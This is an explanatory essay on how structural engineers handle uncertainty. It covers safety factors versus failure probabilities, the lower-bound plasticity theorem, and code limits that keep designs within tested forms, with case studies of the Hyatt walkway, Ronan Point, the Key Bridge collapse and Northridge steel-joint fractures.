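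His argument is convincing where the uncertainty is mostly random variation. A probabilistic calculation shows that the thin concrete roof is more likely to fail under snow than the heavy one. But it would not have revealed the problem with the walkways, because an engineer who put the usual statistics for steel connections into the formula would have found an acceptable β.

In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five things that safety factors are supposed to cover: loads higher than expected, materials worse than expected, imperfect theory of how a part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can describe the first two with probabilities, though not always well. The last three concern mistakes in the theory or its use, and Hansson doubts that anyone can accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong.

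Even the first two are difficult in the tails of the distributions, where records are sparse. Suppose beams have an average strength of 100 and a coefficient of variation of 0.13. If their strengths follow a normal distribution, 22 per cent are weaker than 90. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail towards high values, the figure is 23 per cent. Engineers could not tell the two distributions apart with an ordinary test programme. But the normal distribution puts about 1 beam in 17,000 below a strength of 50, while the lognormal puts about 1 in 16 million there, which is about a thousand times fewer.

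However, Hansson overstates the objection about imperfect theory. Engineers can measure how wrong the theory is for structural forms that laboratories have tested, as Galambos did for continuous steel beams. The objection applies fully to forms with no such test record, like the hotel's box beam connection.

Hansson illustrates the argument with a ship that its builder claims is unsinkable. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for every life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) therefore conclude that probabilities are useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but that safety factors remain necessary against dangers to which nobody can assign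 a meaningful probability.

A defender of probabilities can reply that the analyst left something out. Vrouwenvelder accepts that there are too few data to treat a structural failure probability as a frequency. Reliability analysts therefore usually treat it as a degree of belief, which they revise as they learn more. If an inspector measures a crack in a steel bridge, the reliability index β may rise at first because the engineer knows more, and fall later because the crack was worse than expected.

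The same approach works for the ship. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking. The overall chance of sinking is then about 1 in 100,000, and the cost of each life saved by the lifeboats falls from $1 billion to about $100,000. The engineer can now easily justify the lifeboats using only probabilities.

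The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, but so is any factor of safety chosen to cover unknown mistakes. Doorn and Hansson's argument shows that designers need an allowance for being wrong, but it has trouble explaining why the factor should be 5/3 rather than 3. If no meaningful probability exists, designers can't use one to choose between them. Stating a probability at least lets other people dispute the guess.

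The factor still has a practical advantage, because a committee sets it once for everybody. Designers who had to estimate the chance of their own mistakes would be tempted to choose a small number, especially with a client waiting.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the two sides are answering different questions. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether a decision is good, from a decision method, which people can use to make it. They compare safety factors to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Nobody derived the rule by calculating the value of arriving early and the probability of every kind of crash. Two seconds would leave too little time for people with slow reactions, and four would be safer than necessary. A driver can follow the three-second rule while watching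 the road. On this view, designers could be right to use safety factors even if Freudenthal is right about what makes a structure safe.

Clausen and Cantwell also warn that such rules can support conclusions that go beyond the evidence. In their invented example, a toxicologist finds that 4 milligrams per kilogram of a substance does not harm rats, divides by the customary factor of 10, and declares 0.4 milligrams per kilogram safe for humans. A statistical analysis of the same data would put the highest harmless dose for humans between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams per kilogram. If the true value were at the lower end of that range, the dose declared safe would be more than twice what people can tolerate. Whether a factor of 10 is cautious depends on how much rats and humans differ.

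Their account fits the way codes work better than the other two do, because codes leave probabilities to committees and give designers factors. But it doesn't remove Hansson's difficulty. If nobody can calculate the true probability of failure, a committee has to judge its factors mainly by the record of structures that have stood. Clausen and Cantwell point out that some factors changed gradually over many years, in response to events and research, and that the reasons for some of the changes have been lost. A committee may then find it hard to tell when conditions have changed too much for a factor to still work.

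### Checking and alternative load paths

Vrouwenvelder notes that the probabilistic approach should in principle handle every kind of uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on two separate tools. Quality assurance is meant to remove mistakes, and design for robustness limits the damage when something goes wrong anyway.

Independent checking is the most direct protection against gross error. In the invented example with one serious mistake in 1,000 designs, a checker who catches nine mistakes in ten lowers the total chance of failure from 1 in 5,800 to about 1 in 12,000. That is better than the committee achieved by raising β by 1.

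The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the fabricator's Kansas City drawings as reviewed, but none of them stopped the change to two short rods. Another reviewer adds little if they only confirm that a drawing looks familiar and complete. To catch the mistake, a reviewer had to trace the weight of the lower walkway up to the roof and notice that it now passed through the upper beam. The arithmetic takes a minute, but someone has to redo it rather than rely on the designer's version.

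Design for robustness became a major concern after part of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in east London, collapsed in May 1968. A gas explosion on the 18th floor blew out the concrete wall panels at one corner. The floors above lost their support and fell, breaking the floors below one after another until most of the corner had gone. Four people died. The walls were strong enough to hold up the building, but little held them in place against outward pressure from inside.

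Extra margin on the usual loads would have made little difference, because a gas explosion can press on a wall many times harder than the wind. In 1970 Britain therefore began to require designers of buildings with five or more storeys to show that the building would survive the loss of any one load-bearing member, or else to make that member strong enough to resist a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre. That is some thirty times a typical wind load. To survive the loss, the structure needs an alternative load path, another route by which the weight can reach the ground. For example, the floor above a missing wall might hang from the storeys above or span between the walls on either side.

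An engineer who designs a building to survive the loss of a wall doesn't need to know what might remove it or how likely each cause is. The same check covers a gas explosion, a lorry crash or a mistake in the concrete. Vrouwenvelder explains that engineers following robustness rules assume some local damage will occur and aim to stop it from spreading into a total collapse. However, a building that passes the check for one missing wall may not survive the loss of two.

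Alternative load paths also help little if they share the same flaw. The fourth-floor walkway had six connections to the roof rods, all with the same bad design, and Marshall and colleagues found that any of them could have been the first to fail under that evening's load. When one failed, the others had no spare strength to carry its share. Hansson similarly argues that safety barriers should be as independent of one another as possible.

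### A hazard that grew

Even a sound, well-checked design can become unsafe if the loads change after the structure is built. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977. According to *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), an interim report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, its designers followed a 1969 specification that did not mention ships hitting bridges. They still protected the main piers with fenders of timber and crushable concrete and four dolphins (round barriers standing in the water).

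The protection worked in 1980, when the *Blue Nagoya*, a 390-foot containership, lost its steering and hit Pier 17. The collision destroyed the fender, but the ship stopped and the columns suffered only minor damage. Workers then rebuilt the fender to the original design criteria. On 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, 984 feet long and about ten times as heavy as the *Blue Nagoya*, lost power and hit the same pier without touching any of the dolphins. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six road workers died.

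Inspectors found the bridge in satisfactory condition in May 2023 and judged that the pier protection was in place and working. They were looking for changes in the bridge, but the important change was that larger ships had been coming to Baltimore for years, partly because of the expansion of the Panama Canal in 2016.

A method for assessing the danger had existed since 1991. After a ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, the NTSB called for standards on pier protection, and AASHTO eventually published a guide for calculating the risk. For each pier and type of ship, the engineer multiplies five quantities:

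AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

AF is the annual frequency of collapse, and N is the number of ships a year. PA is the probability that a ship goes off course, PG the probability that it then hits the pier, and PC the probability that the hit makes the bridge collapse. PF adjusts for dolphins, islands or anything else that might block the ship. Adding up the results gives the risk for the whole bridge.

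After the collapse, the NTSB did the calculation with recent ship traffic, which came to 3,775 passages in 2023. It found a collapse frequency of 0.0029 a year, or about 1 in 340, almost 30 times AASHTO's limit of 0.0001 for a critical bridge. Nearly all of the risk came from the two piers beside the shipping channel. Over 75 years of such traffic, the chance of a collapse would be about 1 in 5. The American bridge code sets a target of a 1 in 4,300 chance that a girder reaches its limit state in the same period, but that figure covers dead load and traffic on the deck, not ship collisions.

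In Vrouwenvelder's terms, this was a known hazard that the owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had not examined. AASHTO had recommended that owners assess bridges built before 1991, but neither AASHTO nor the federal highway agency could require them to. The case also supports Doorn and Hansson's view that probabilities are useful for setting priorities, since this calculation would have identified the two vulnerable piers and no safety factor on the weight of cars would have revealed the danger. But the calculation depended on an earlier disaster having put ships on the list of hazards, and on someone updating the ship traffic figures.

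The NTSB identified 68 other bridges in the United States that ocean-going ships pass under and that nobody had assessed using recent traffic data. It asked their 30 owners to calculate the risk and, where it was too high, to find ways to reduce it. The Banner reported that by the board's hearing in November 2025, a dozen bridges, including Maryland's Bay Bridge, had failed to meet the risk threshold.

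Some of the remedies don't involve the strength of the piers. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the ship's first loss of power to a loose signal wire and recommends changes to how electrical equipment is inspected. It also recommends better guidance on systems that stop drivers from entering a bridge in danger. The Key Bridge had no such system, but police were at both ends because of the maintenance work. When the ship's pilot raised the alarm, the police stopped traffic, and the bridge was clear of traffic about 48 seconds before the impact, but nobody warned the road crew.

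## Why can a design be checked without knowing how the structure will really behave?

An engineer checks a part of a structure by comparing its load effect with its resistance. Heyman (2018) argues in *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings* that nobody can calculate the real forces in the parts, though the check seems to require knowing them. Jacques Heyman helped develop the modern theory of how steel frames collapse and later applied it to cathedrals.

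His example is a four-legged restaurant table on hard pavement. The laws of balance provide three equations for four unknown leg forces. A computer can find a fourth equation by assuming that every leg touches a rigid floor, but real tables rock, and a leg that is a fraction of a millimetre off the ground carries no load. Steel frames have the same problem, because builders never set the column footings at exactly the levels on the drawings, and the ground then settles by unknown amounts. Even small differences in level can greatly change the forces in the frame.

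Suppose a square table has to carry 4 kilonewtons at its centre, and each leg can bear 1 kilonewton. The legs are just strong enough if they share the load equally. But if one leg is slightly short, the load rests on the two legs of the other diagonal, which reach their limit at 2 kilonewtons. If the legs are stubs of soft metal, those two squash slightly while still bearing 1 kilonewton each. The table sinks until all four legs touch the ground, and it can then carry the full 4 kilonewtons. Glass legs of the same strength would shatter at 2 kilonewtons. Assuming equal sharing therefore gives the correct capacity for the metal table, even though it gives the wrong forces in the legs at smaller loads.

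### The lower-bound theorem

The metal table illustrates the lower-bound theorem of plasticity, which Heyman calls the safe theorem. If at least one set of internal forces balances the loads and nowhere exceeds the strength of the structure, a ductile structure will not collapse under those loads, even though the real forces may be quite different.

Engineers used this kind of reasoning long before they could prove it. William Rankine studied the strength of soil with an equivalent technique in the mid-nineteenth century, according to *Plasticity Theory* (Lubliner, 2006). *Limit Design of Beams and Frames* (Greenberg and Prager, 1952) presented the principles for beams and frames. *Extended limit design theorems for continuous media* (Drucker, Prager and Greenberg, 1952) extended earlier results on safe loads to any history of loading and to any perfectly plastic material, meaning one that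 keeps deforming at constant stress once it yields.

A steel beam comes close to this ideal when it bends. Once a cross-section has yielded through its full depth, the beam turns there as if it had a stiff hinge. This plastic hinge resists rotation with a constant moment, the plastic moment M_p. In *Plastic Collapse*, a University of Cambridge laboratory handout, students make one by loading a strip of soft steel until it has a large kink and the load stops rising. A structure collapses when it has enough plastic hinges to move like a linkage.

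The proof compares the energy the load supplies with the energy the hinges absorb. For a beam or frame, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the structure does collapse under a load W. The load moves down a small distance δ and does work Wδ, while each hinge turns through a small angle θᵢ. Together the hinges absorb Σ M_p θᵢ.
2. Let Mᵢ* be the moments that the designer wrote down at the same places. Because they balance the load, the principle of virtual work gives Wδ = Σ Mᵢ*θᵢ for this movement, even if the Mᵢ* are not the real moments.
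3. The designer kept every Mᵢ* below M_p. The load therefore supplies less energy than the hinges would absorb, so the collapse cannot happen.

This argument does not use the real forces in the structure before collapse. Lubliner shows that when a structure collapses under constant load, its internal stresses stop changing, so none of the movement comes from elastic stretching. A column that has sunk slightly, or a beam that builders forced into place, affects when yielding starts but not the load at which the structure collapses.

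The proof relies on several conditions. The forces must balance in every part, including the joints. Each part that yields must keep its strength while it deforms far enough for the other parts to take up their share. The structure's shape must change so little before collapse that forces calculated for the original shape still balance, and the load must build up slowly. As the material yields, it must absorb at least as much energy as any other set of forces within its strength could supply over the same movement. The standard theory of metals assumes this last condition, but friction does not satisfy it.

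### A beam fixed at both ends

The six-metre floor beam from the opening example had a calculated resistance of 75 kilonewton-metres. Suppose that this is its plastic moment and that its ends are now fixed so that they cannot turn. A uniform load w bends the beam one way at midspan and the other way at its ends. For a span L, balance requires only that

M_end + M_mid = wL²/8

where both moments are counted as positive. The designer can divide the total in any way, provided that neither moment exceeds M_p.

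| Assumed division | End moment | Midspan moment | Load shown to be safe | Six-metre beam (kN per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends free to turn | 0 | wL²/8 | 8M_p/L² | 16.7 |
| Elastic beam, perfectly rigid supports | wL²/12 | wL²/24 | 12M_p/L² | 25.0 |
| Equal moments | wL²/16 | wL²/16 | 16M_p/L² | 33.3 |

Welleman (2021), in *Limit Analysis*, follows such a beam to collapse. It stays elastic until the load reaches 12M_p/L², when the ends yield and the midspan moment is half of M_p. The ends then rotate while still resisting with M_p, so the beam carries any further load as if its ends were free to rotate. An extra 4M_p/L² raises the midspan moment to M_p, and the beam collapses at a total load of 16M_p/L².

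Assuming that the ends can rotate freely is therefore safe, but it leaves half the beam's capacity unused. It also describes the beam's real behavior badly, since it puts no moment at the ends, where the elastic moment is largest. The theorem explains why designers can safely treat a bolted beam end as a free hinge, as long as the connection can turn without breaking.

An engineer can also estimate the collapse load by guessing where the hinges will form. With hinges at both ends and at midspan, if the middle drops by δ, the load does work wLδ/2 and the hinges absorb 8M_pδ/L. Setting the two equal gives 16M_p/L² again. If the engineer wrongly puts the middle hinge a quarter of the way along the beam, the estimate rises to 21.3M_p/L², which is a third too high. The University of Cambridge warns its students that this method never gives less than the true collapse load. A wrong guess about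 the forces gives a low estimate instead, so if the two methods agree, as they do at 16M_p/L², the engineer has found the true collapse load.

The theorem covers collapse but not sag. In an ideal fixed beam, adding the last quarter of the load, from 12 to 16M_p/L², increases the midspan sag to 2.7 times what it was when the ends first yielded. *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand* (University of British Columbia, 2024) warns that displacements may become excessive before a structure reaches its calculated capacity. The designer still has to check the serviceability limit states, for which a realistic estimate of stiffness does matter.

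### The force distribution as a certificate

A certificate is information supplied with a design that lets a checker confirm a property without repeating the search that produced the design. For a ductile structure, a list of internal forces can serve as a certificate. The designer of a large frame may try many distributions of forces before finding one that needs little steel, and since the 1970s engineers have increasingly used computers for this search. The checker only has to confirm that the forces balance at each joint and that no member carries more force than its strength allows. The check is the same whether the forces came from an expert, a computer program or a lucky guess. An AI system's output could also be checked without regard to how it was produced, if it came with a comparable certificate.

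The elastic calculations made by ordinary structural software can also serve as a certificate. Heyman thinks engineers can rely on them because they describe one state in which the structure could safely carry its loads, though he complains that codes are written as if they described its actual state. For the fixed beam, the elastic calculation certifies three quarters of the true capacity.

For a masonry arch, the certificate can be a drawing. The designer draws the line of thrust, the path along which compression passes from stone to stone, and the checker confirms that it stays inside the masonry. Heyman recounts that in the eighteenth century Couplet found that the thinnest semicircular arch able to carry its own weight has a thickness of just over a tenth of its radius. An arch twice that thick has what Heyman calls a geometrical factor of safety of 2. Many Gothic flying buttresses are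 even easier to assess for large thrusts from the vault, because a straight line from end to end fits inside the stone, so only the stone's crushing strength limits how large a thrust they can carry. An engineer can also calculate the minimum thrust, below which the buttress would fall inwards.

A failed check proves much less than a successful one. If the six-metre beam had to carry 25 kilonewtons per metre, a designer who assumed its ends were free to rotate would reject it, although it can carry 33. To settle whether the beam is strong enough, someone has to find either a distribution of internal forces that passes the check or a way for the beam to collapse under the required load.

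A certificate is also only as reliable as the loads and strengths used in it. The theorem lets engineers check a ductile structure without knowing the real forces in it, but somebody still has to test the parts to find out how strong they are. At the Hyatt Regency hotel, balancing the forces would have revealed the doubled load on the upper walkway's beams, but not how little the untested connection could carry.

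### How codes secure ductility

Real parts can deform only so far before they lose strength. Codes therefore have detailing rules that make the theorem's assumption of ductility reasonable. For example, limits on plate thickness in steel beams help keep a flange from crumpling while a plastic hinge turns. In concrete, designers put closely spaced steel hoops around the regions where they expect hinges, to hold the concrete together as it compresses. They also keep lapped splices, where one reinforcing bar overlaps the next, out of those regions.

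Some codes limit how far the designer's chosen forces can depart from the elastic ones. Paulay, in *Seismic Design in Reinforced Concrete*, describes a New Zealand rule that lets designers reduce moments in the beams of earthquake-resistant frames by up to 30 per cent of the largest elastic moment in the span. He explains that a larger departure might cause wide cracks in moderate earthquakes, and that the beam might not be ductile enough where the moment has been reduced. Dividing the moments equally in the fixed beam lowers the elastic end moment by 25 per cent, which would be within the limit. Assuming free ends lowers it by 100 per cent. Both distributions satisfy the theorem, but the second would require much more rotation at the ends of a concrete beam with little reinforcement there.

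Detailing cannot make every part ductile. Concrete, for instance, can fail suddenly in shear. Capacity design makes chosen ductile parts yield first, which limits the force that reaches the brittle ones. Fardis (2018), in *Capacity design*, traces the basic idea to a 1961 book by Blume, Newmark and Corning and credits Tom Paulay, a leading figure in New Zealand's research on ductile concrete buildings, with developing it further and making it widely known.

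Paulay compares the structure to a chain with one deliberately weak, ductile link. The designer estimates the greatest force this link could transmit and makes the other links stronger than that. In a building frame, the weak links are usually the ends of the beams. If the columns yielded instead, hinges could form at the top and bottom of every column in one storey, and that storey could fold sideways. Hinges in the beams spread the movement over many floors.

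The beam's nominal strength is too low a figure for this purpose, because steel is often stronger than its grade requires and hardens as it stretches. Paulay therefore multiplies the nominal strength by an overstrength factor, typically between 1.25 and 1.60. For columns he applies a further factor of 1.3 to 1.9, because shaking distributes moments through a building differently from the steady sideways load in the calculation. If a beam has a nominal strength of 100 kilonewton-metres where it meets a column, and the factors are 1.4 and 1.5, the columns above and below that joint need a combined strength of 210 kilonewton-metres. Paulay does not reduce the columns' strength by the usual resistance factor φ, because 210 is already a high estimate of what they will have to resist.

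Extra strength in the wrong place can therefore make a building more dangerous. If a contractor gives the beams, but not the columns, stronger steel than the designer specified, the columns may yield first. It is also uncertain how much stronger than the beams the columns should be. Vijayanarayanan, Goswami and Murty (2017) report that codes differ considerably in the ratio of column to beam strength they require.

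Capacity design gives the checker an upper limit on the force in a brittle part, however strong the earthquake is. To set this limit, the checker has to know how strong the weak link could be.

### Where the theorem fails

Buckling breaks the condition that the structure keeps its shape. A steel rod 10 millimetres thick and a metre long, with a yield stress of 345 megapascals, could carry about 27 kilonewtons in compression if it stayed straight. If its ends are free to turn, it bows sideways at about 1 kilonewton. Codes therefore give slender columns a lower strength, but the theorem still does not fully apply. A bowed column may lose strength as it deforms further, so engineers cannot rely on it to hold its share of the load while other members take up theirs. If the real force in the column is higher than the one in the certificate, the column may buckle even though the certificate passed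 the check.

Brittle materials have a similar problem. If the fixed beam were made of glass, its ends would crack at a load of 12M/L², where M is the greatest moment the glass can bear. The midspan moment would then jump from 0.5M to 1.5M, and the beam would break. A certificate for 16M/L² would overstate the beam's capacity by a third. Heyman excludes glass and cast iron from the theory. Even steel can fracture with little warning, as it did at many welded connections in California's 1994 Northridge earthquake.

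Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loading, and it can occur at stresses well below yield. It depends on the real stresses, so a certificate based on the wrong stresses does not protect against it. Suppose a bridge designer assumes the ends of a beam are free to rotate, although they are welded to a stiff support. The certificate shows no moment at the welds, but every passing truck bends them. After millions of trucks a weld may crack, even if the beam could easily carry the heaviest single truck. Bridge codes treat fatigue as a separate limit state.

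Friction causes trouble because its strength depends on how hard two surfaces press together. Suppose a brick weighing 30 newtons exactly fits the gap between two rigid walls, and friction can reach half the pressing force. If each wall presses on the brick with 30 newtons, friction provides 15 newtons on each side and the forces balance. But nothing makes the walls press on the brick. If it is placed loosely in the gap, it falls, even though every line of the certificate is correct.

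Lubliner notes that in 1954 Daniel Drucker published a counterexample, involving friction, to the theorem. Engineers can still get a safe answer for some materials that don't meet the theorem's conditions, because Radenkovic and later researchers showed that the real structure will carry at least as much as an imaginary one made of a suitably weaker material that does meet them.

Heyman's theory of masonry avoids the difficulty by assuming that stones do not slide. It also assumes that stone has no strength in tension and never crushes. Bagi's *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails* shows that ruling out sliding may not be enough if individual blocks can resist tension, as real stones can. In one of her examples, a five-block arch collapses when its middle block drops straight down between its neighbours as they move apart. A set of forces can balance the weight on paper,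 but it includes friction at joints that open during the collapse. Bagi says that even a very inexperienced engineer would see that this arch will fall, but she is concerned that a computer could approve the same arrangement hidden inside a complicated three-dimensional structure.

A certificate showing that the loads balance without friction would rule out this kind of collapse. It would not be enough for another of her examples, a leaning tower of two blocks in which the weight of the upper block passes exactly through the corner it would tip over. The forces balance, but the slightest push brings the block down, so the checker also has to work out what happens if the block moves a little.

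## How do codes keep designs within tested forms, and what has happened outside them?

Showing that the forces in a structure balance proves little if nobody knows how its parts behave, so codes steer designers towards parts that engineers have tested or used for a long time. They do this mostly through limits that a designer may not notice until a drawing violates one.

### The limits in a rule book

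Every standard has a scope clause, which states what it covers. AISC's *Prequalified Connections for Special and Intermediate Steel Moment Frames for Seismic Applications* (2022), known as AISC 358, lists joints between beams and columns for earthquake-resistant frames. Its approval of a joint holds only if engineers and builders follow all of its requirements. The scope clause also allows a designer to use an unlisted joint, or a listed one outside the standard's limits, by giving the local authority satisfactory evidence that it works.

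Other clauses limit proportions. The steel specification recommends keeping a column's length below 200 times its radius of gyration, which measures how far the material lies from the centre of the cross-section. The metre-long steel rod that buckles at about 1 kilonewton has a radius of gyration of 2.5 millimetres, so its ratio is 400. Codes also limit height. In regions with strong earthquakes, the American load standard generally limits buildings that rely on reinforced concrete walls to 160 feet, or 240 feet if their layout meets extra conditions.

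A deemed-to-satisfy rule lets a designer skip a calculation by staying within set proportions. Under the American concrete code, a beam resting on two simple supports needs no sag calculation if its depth is at least a sixteenth of its span and it supports no partitions that sagging could damage. A six-metre beam must therefore be at least 375 millimetres deep to qualify. A designer can use a shallower beam, but must calculate the sag.

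Some formulas apply only within the range of sizes that laboratories have tested. In one type of joint, bolts fasten a steel plate on the end of the beam to the column. AISC lists the dimensions that have passed tests and requires every part of the joint to fall within them. The simplest version covers beams from 350 to 600 millimetres deep and end plates from 13 to 57 millimetres thick. If the beam supports a concrete floor slab, further conditions apply, such as leaving out the studs near the column that would tie the slab to the beam.

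In earthquake design, a building's form also affects how strong it has to be. Reis and Bonowitz explain in *Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings in Earthquakes* that codes let engineers design more ductile systems for smaller forces. The current American load standard takes the sideways force that would act on a fully elastic building and divides it by 8 for the most ductile steel frames, but only by 3 for steel frames without special earthquake detailing. If the elastic force is 24 meganewtons, the ductile frame needs a design strength of 3 meganewtons and the other needs 8. A frame that the code wrongly treats as ductile would therefore have less than half the strength it needs.

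### Welded steel frames before 1994

American codes gave this favourable treatment to welded steel moment frames. In a moment frame, rigid joints between beams and columns resist sideways forces, so the building needs no diagonal braces or solid walls. Builders usually made the joint by welding the beam's top and bottom flanges to the face of the column and bolting the beam's web, the upright plate between the flanges, to a smaller plate on the column. Engineers expected the beam to yield near the joint and rotate 0.015 to 0.02 radians, about one degree, without losing much strength. According to Reis and Bonowitz, many thought these buildings were practically immune to structural damage in earthquakes.

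Little evidence supported this. Early frames had rigid joints almost everywhere a beam met a column, so each member could be small, and laboratories therefore tested small members too. The tests showed that the joint could be very ductile, although some welds fractured. As labour became more expensive, builders found it cheaper to make only a few joints rigid and to use much larger beams there. If two beams bend into the same curve and one is twice as deep, its flanges stretch twice as much. The welds in the new frames therefore had to withstand greater strains than those in the early tests.

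The materials changed as well. In the mid-1960s, builders adopted a faster welding process, usually with wire that produced welds with little resistance to cracking. In the 1980s, many mills began making steel from scrap, and small amounts of other elements in the steel made it stronger. Beams sold with a minimum yield stress of 36,000 pounds per square inch often had an actual yield stress near 50,000 or above. A stronger beam can put more force on its welds before it yields, so the extra strength made the joint more likely to break.

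Laboratory tests had given some warning. In the second half of the 1980s, beams about 18 inches deep performed poorly, but the researchers did not treat the weld fractures as a major concern. In tests of larger beams in the early 1990s, nearly 80 per cent of the joints failed at the bottom flange weld. The Uniform Building Code, a model code used in the western United States, had prescribed the joint for earthquake-resistant frames since 1985. Reis and Bonowitz note that codes standardized it "even for untested sizes and unprecedented frame configurations", so a designer could follow the code and still go beyond what had been tested.

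Earlier earthquakes had done little to correct the mistake. Few welded moment frames stood near the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, which caused brittle fractures in two that were under construction. Builders repaired them. The Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 damaged the joints of at least five buildings, but inspectors found most of this damage only after 1994, when they knew where to look. Earthquake reports also tended to group all steel buildings together, so welded frames got credit for the good record of older riveted and bolted ones.

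### The Northridge earthquake

After the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, inspectors found brittle fractures in the joints of steel buildings from one to 26 storeys high. Some of the buildings were 30 years old and others were still under construction. Cracks usually started at the weld between the beam's bottom flange and the column. Some stayed in the weld, others ran into the column, and a few crossed it completely. Many fractures started after very little yielding, and some while the frame was still almost entirely elastic.

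The damage was also hard to see. Many buildings with broken joints stood straight and had little damage to their walls and ceilings, so inspectors had to strip off finishes and fireproofing to reach the steel. At least one building had so many fractures that demolishing it was more practical than repairing it.

No welded moment frame collapsed, only a handful lost much of their resistance to sideways forces, and half of those inspected had no joint damage. After a bottom weld broke, the top flange and the bolts in the web could still carry some of the moment. But relatively few of the buildings were where the shaking was strongest, so their survival doesn't show that the same frames would survive a more severe earthquake.

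The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) funded a research programme by the SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of Californian engineering and research organizations. It included more than 120 full-scale tests of joints. Reis and Bonowitz's account, which the partnership commissioned, describes several weaknesses that made the joint prone to fracture:

- The joint was weaker than the beam it connected, although the bending moment was greatest there.
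- Welders often sat on the top flange and reached down to weld the bottom one. The beam's web interrupted each pass, which left defects in the middle of the weld.
- A steel bar behind the weld, which builders normally left in place, hid these defects from inspectors, and ultrasonic testing could not reliably find them.
- Designers assumed that the bolted web carried nearly all the shear, but the flanges carried much of it, which added stress at the welds.

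Steel had broken like this during the Second World War, when welded Liberty ships broke up in conditions that would not have threatened the riveted ships before them (AISC, 2006). The builders had changed how the plates were joined, so the good record of riveted ships no longer applied.

### What the approved list requires now

In 1994 the organization behind the Uniform Building Code made an emergency change requiring engineers to test the joints in moment frames under repeated loading. AISC published its first list of approved connections in 2005. A joint qualifies for the most ductile class of frame if a test specimen reaches a storey drift angle of 0.04 radians and still resists at least 80 per cent of the beam's plastic moment. At that angle, a storey four metres high leans by 160 millimetres. About 0.01 radians of the drift comes from elastic bending, so the joint must provide roughly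 0.03 radians of plastic rotation, well above what engineers had assumed before Northridge. Joints for the intermediate class must reach a drift angle of 0.02 radians.

One of the approved joints is the reduced beam section, in which the fabricator trims a shallow curve from both sides of each flange a short distance from the column. The trimmed part is the weakest, so the beam yields there and limits the force on the welds. In a beam 900 millimetres deep with flanges 300 millimetres wide and 25 thick, AISC's rules allow the following dimensions:

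| Dimension | Rule | Allowed range (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from column to start of cut | 0.5 to 0.75 of flange width | 150 to 225 |
| Length of cut | 0.65 to 0.85 of beam depth | 585 to 765 |
| Greatest depth of cut on each side | 0.1 to 0.25 of flange width | 30 to 75 |

The cut lowers the beam's plastic section modulus, Z, by

2ct(d − t)

where c is the depth of the cut, t the flange thickness and d the beam depth. If the web is 15 millimetres thick, the full beam has a Z of about 9.27 million cubic millimetres. A 60-millimetre cut removes 2 × 60 × 25 × 875, or 2.63 million, leaving 72 per cent. The designer then estimates the greatest moment that this section could produce, using the expected strength of the steel rather than its specified minimum, and checks whether the beam can resist the resulting moment at the face of the column.

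This procedure applies only within numerical limits on the beam and column. FEMA's *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, which came out of the SAC programme, gave an early set of these limits for the most ductile frames, and the current limits are wider.

| Limit for a reduced beam section | FEMA | AISC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest beam (nominal) | 36 inches | 44 inches |
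| Heaviest beam | 300 pounds per foot | 408 pounds per foot |
| Thickest beam flange | 44 mm | 53 mm |
| Column depth (nominal) | 12 or 14 inches | up to 40 inches |
| Smallest ratio of span to depth | 7 | 7 |

The last limit addresses the problem that grew as beams became deeper. A beam 44 inches deep must have a clear span of at least 308 inches (7.8 metres), because a deep, short beam would put too much strain on its ends.

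The size limits reflect how far the committee is willing to rely on the evidence. A beam weighing 420 pounds per foot may work well, but the committee has not approved it. The list grew from two types of connection in 2005 to five in 2010 and nine in 2016, according to ENR's *AISC Standard Update Includes Nine Prequalified Steel Moment Connections*. The 2022 edition has eleven if the versions of the bolted end plate count as one. Each type has its own chapter with its limits, fabrication requirements and a step-by-step design procedure (AISC 2016).

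The approval also covers details that the old one left to custom. AISC 358 specifies where builders must remove the bar behind a weld, how smooth a cut edge must be and which parts of the beam must stay free of attachments. Before 1994, a joint could match the standard drawing and still have weld metal or steel unlike anything in the early tests.

### Shear in deep concrete

Long before steel frames, Galileo described large ships and obelisks that broke up after their makers scaled them up from smaller, successful ones. When a builder doubles every dimension of a beam, its weight increases eightfold but its cross-sectional area increases only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight at least doubles. Engineers can find this problem with an ordinary calculation, because the calculation includes the weight. Deep concrete members have another weakness, which the American concrete code did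 not account for until more than fifty years had passed.

The weakness is in shear, the tendency of one part of a beam to slide past the next. Steel stirrups resist this sliding, but builders usually find it easier to make a foundation slab thicker and leave them out. From 1963 until the 2014 edition, ACI's rules gave the shear strength of a member without stirrups essentially as

V_c = (1.9√f′_c + 2,500ρVd/M)bd

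Here f′_c is the compressive strength of the concrete in pounds per square inch, ρ is the proportion of lengthwise steel, and V and M are the shear force and bending moment. The width is b, and the effective depth d is the distance from the compressed face to the steel. The expression in brackets has the same value for beams of any size with the same shape, material and loading pattern. According to the formula, doubling the depth and span therefore doubles the shear strength.

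The formula rested on a large set of tests, but *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) points out that the specimens had an average effective depth of only 340 millimetres. Engineers have since used the formula for much deeper members. The foundation slab of the Wilshire Grand Center, a 73-storey tower in Los Angeles, is 5.4 metres thick, although its designers allowed for the effect of size. Even now, only 4 per cent of shear tests have used members with an effective depth of more than a metre.

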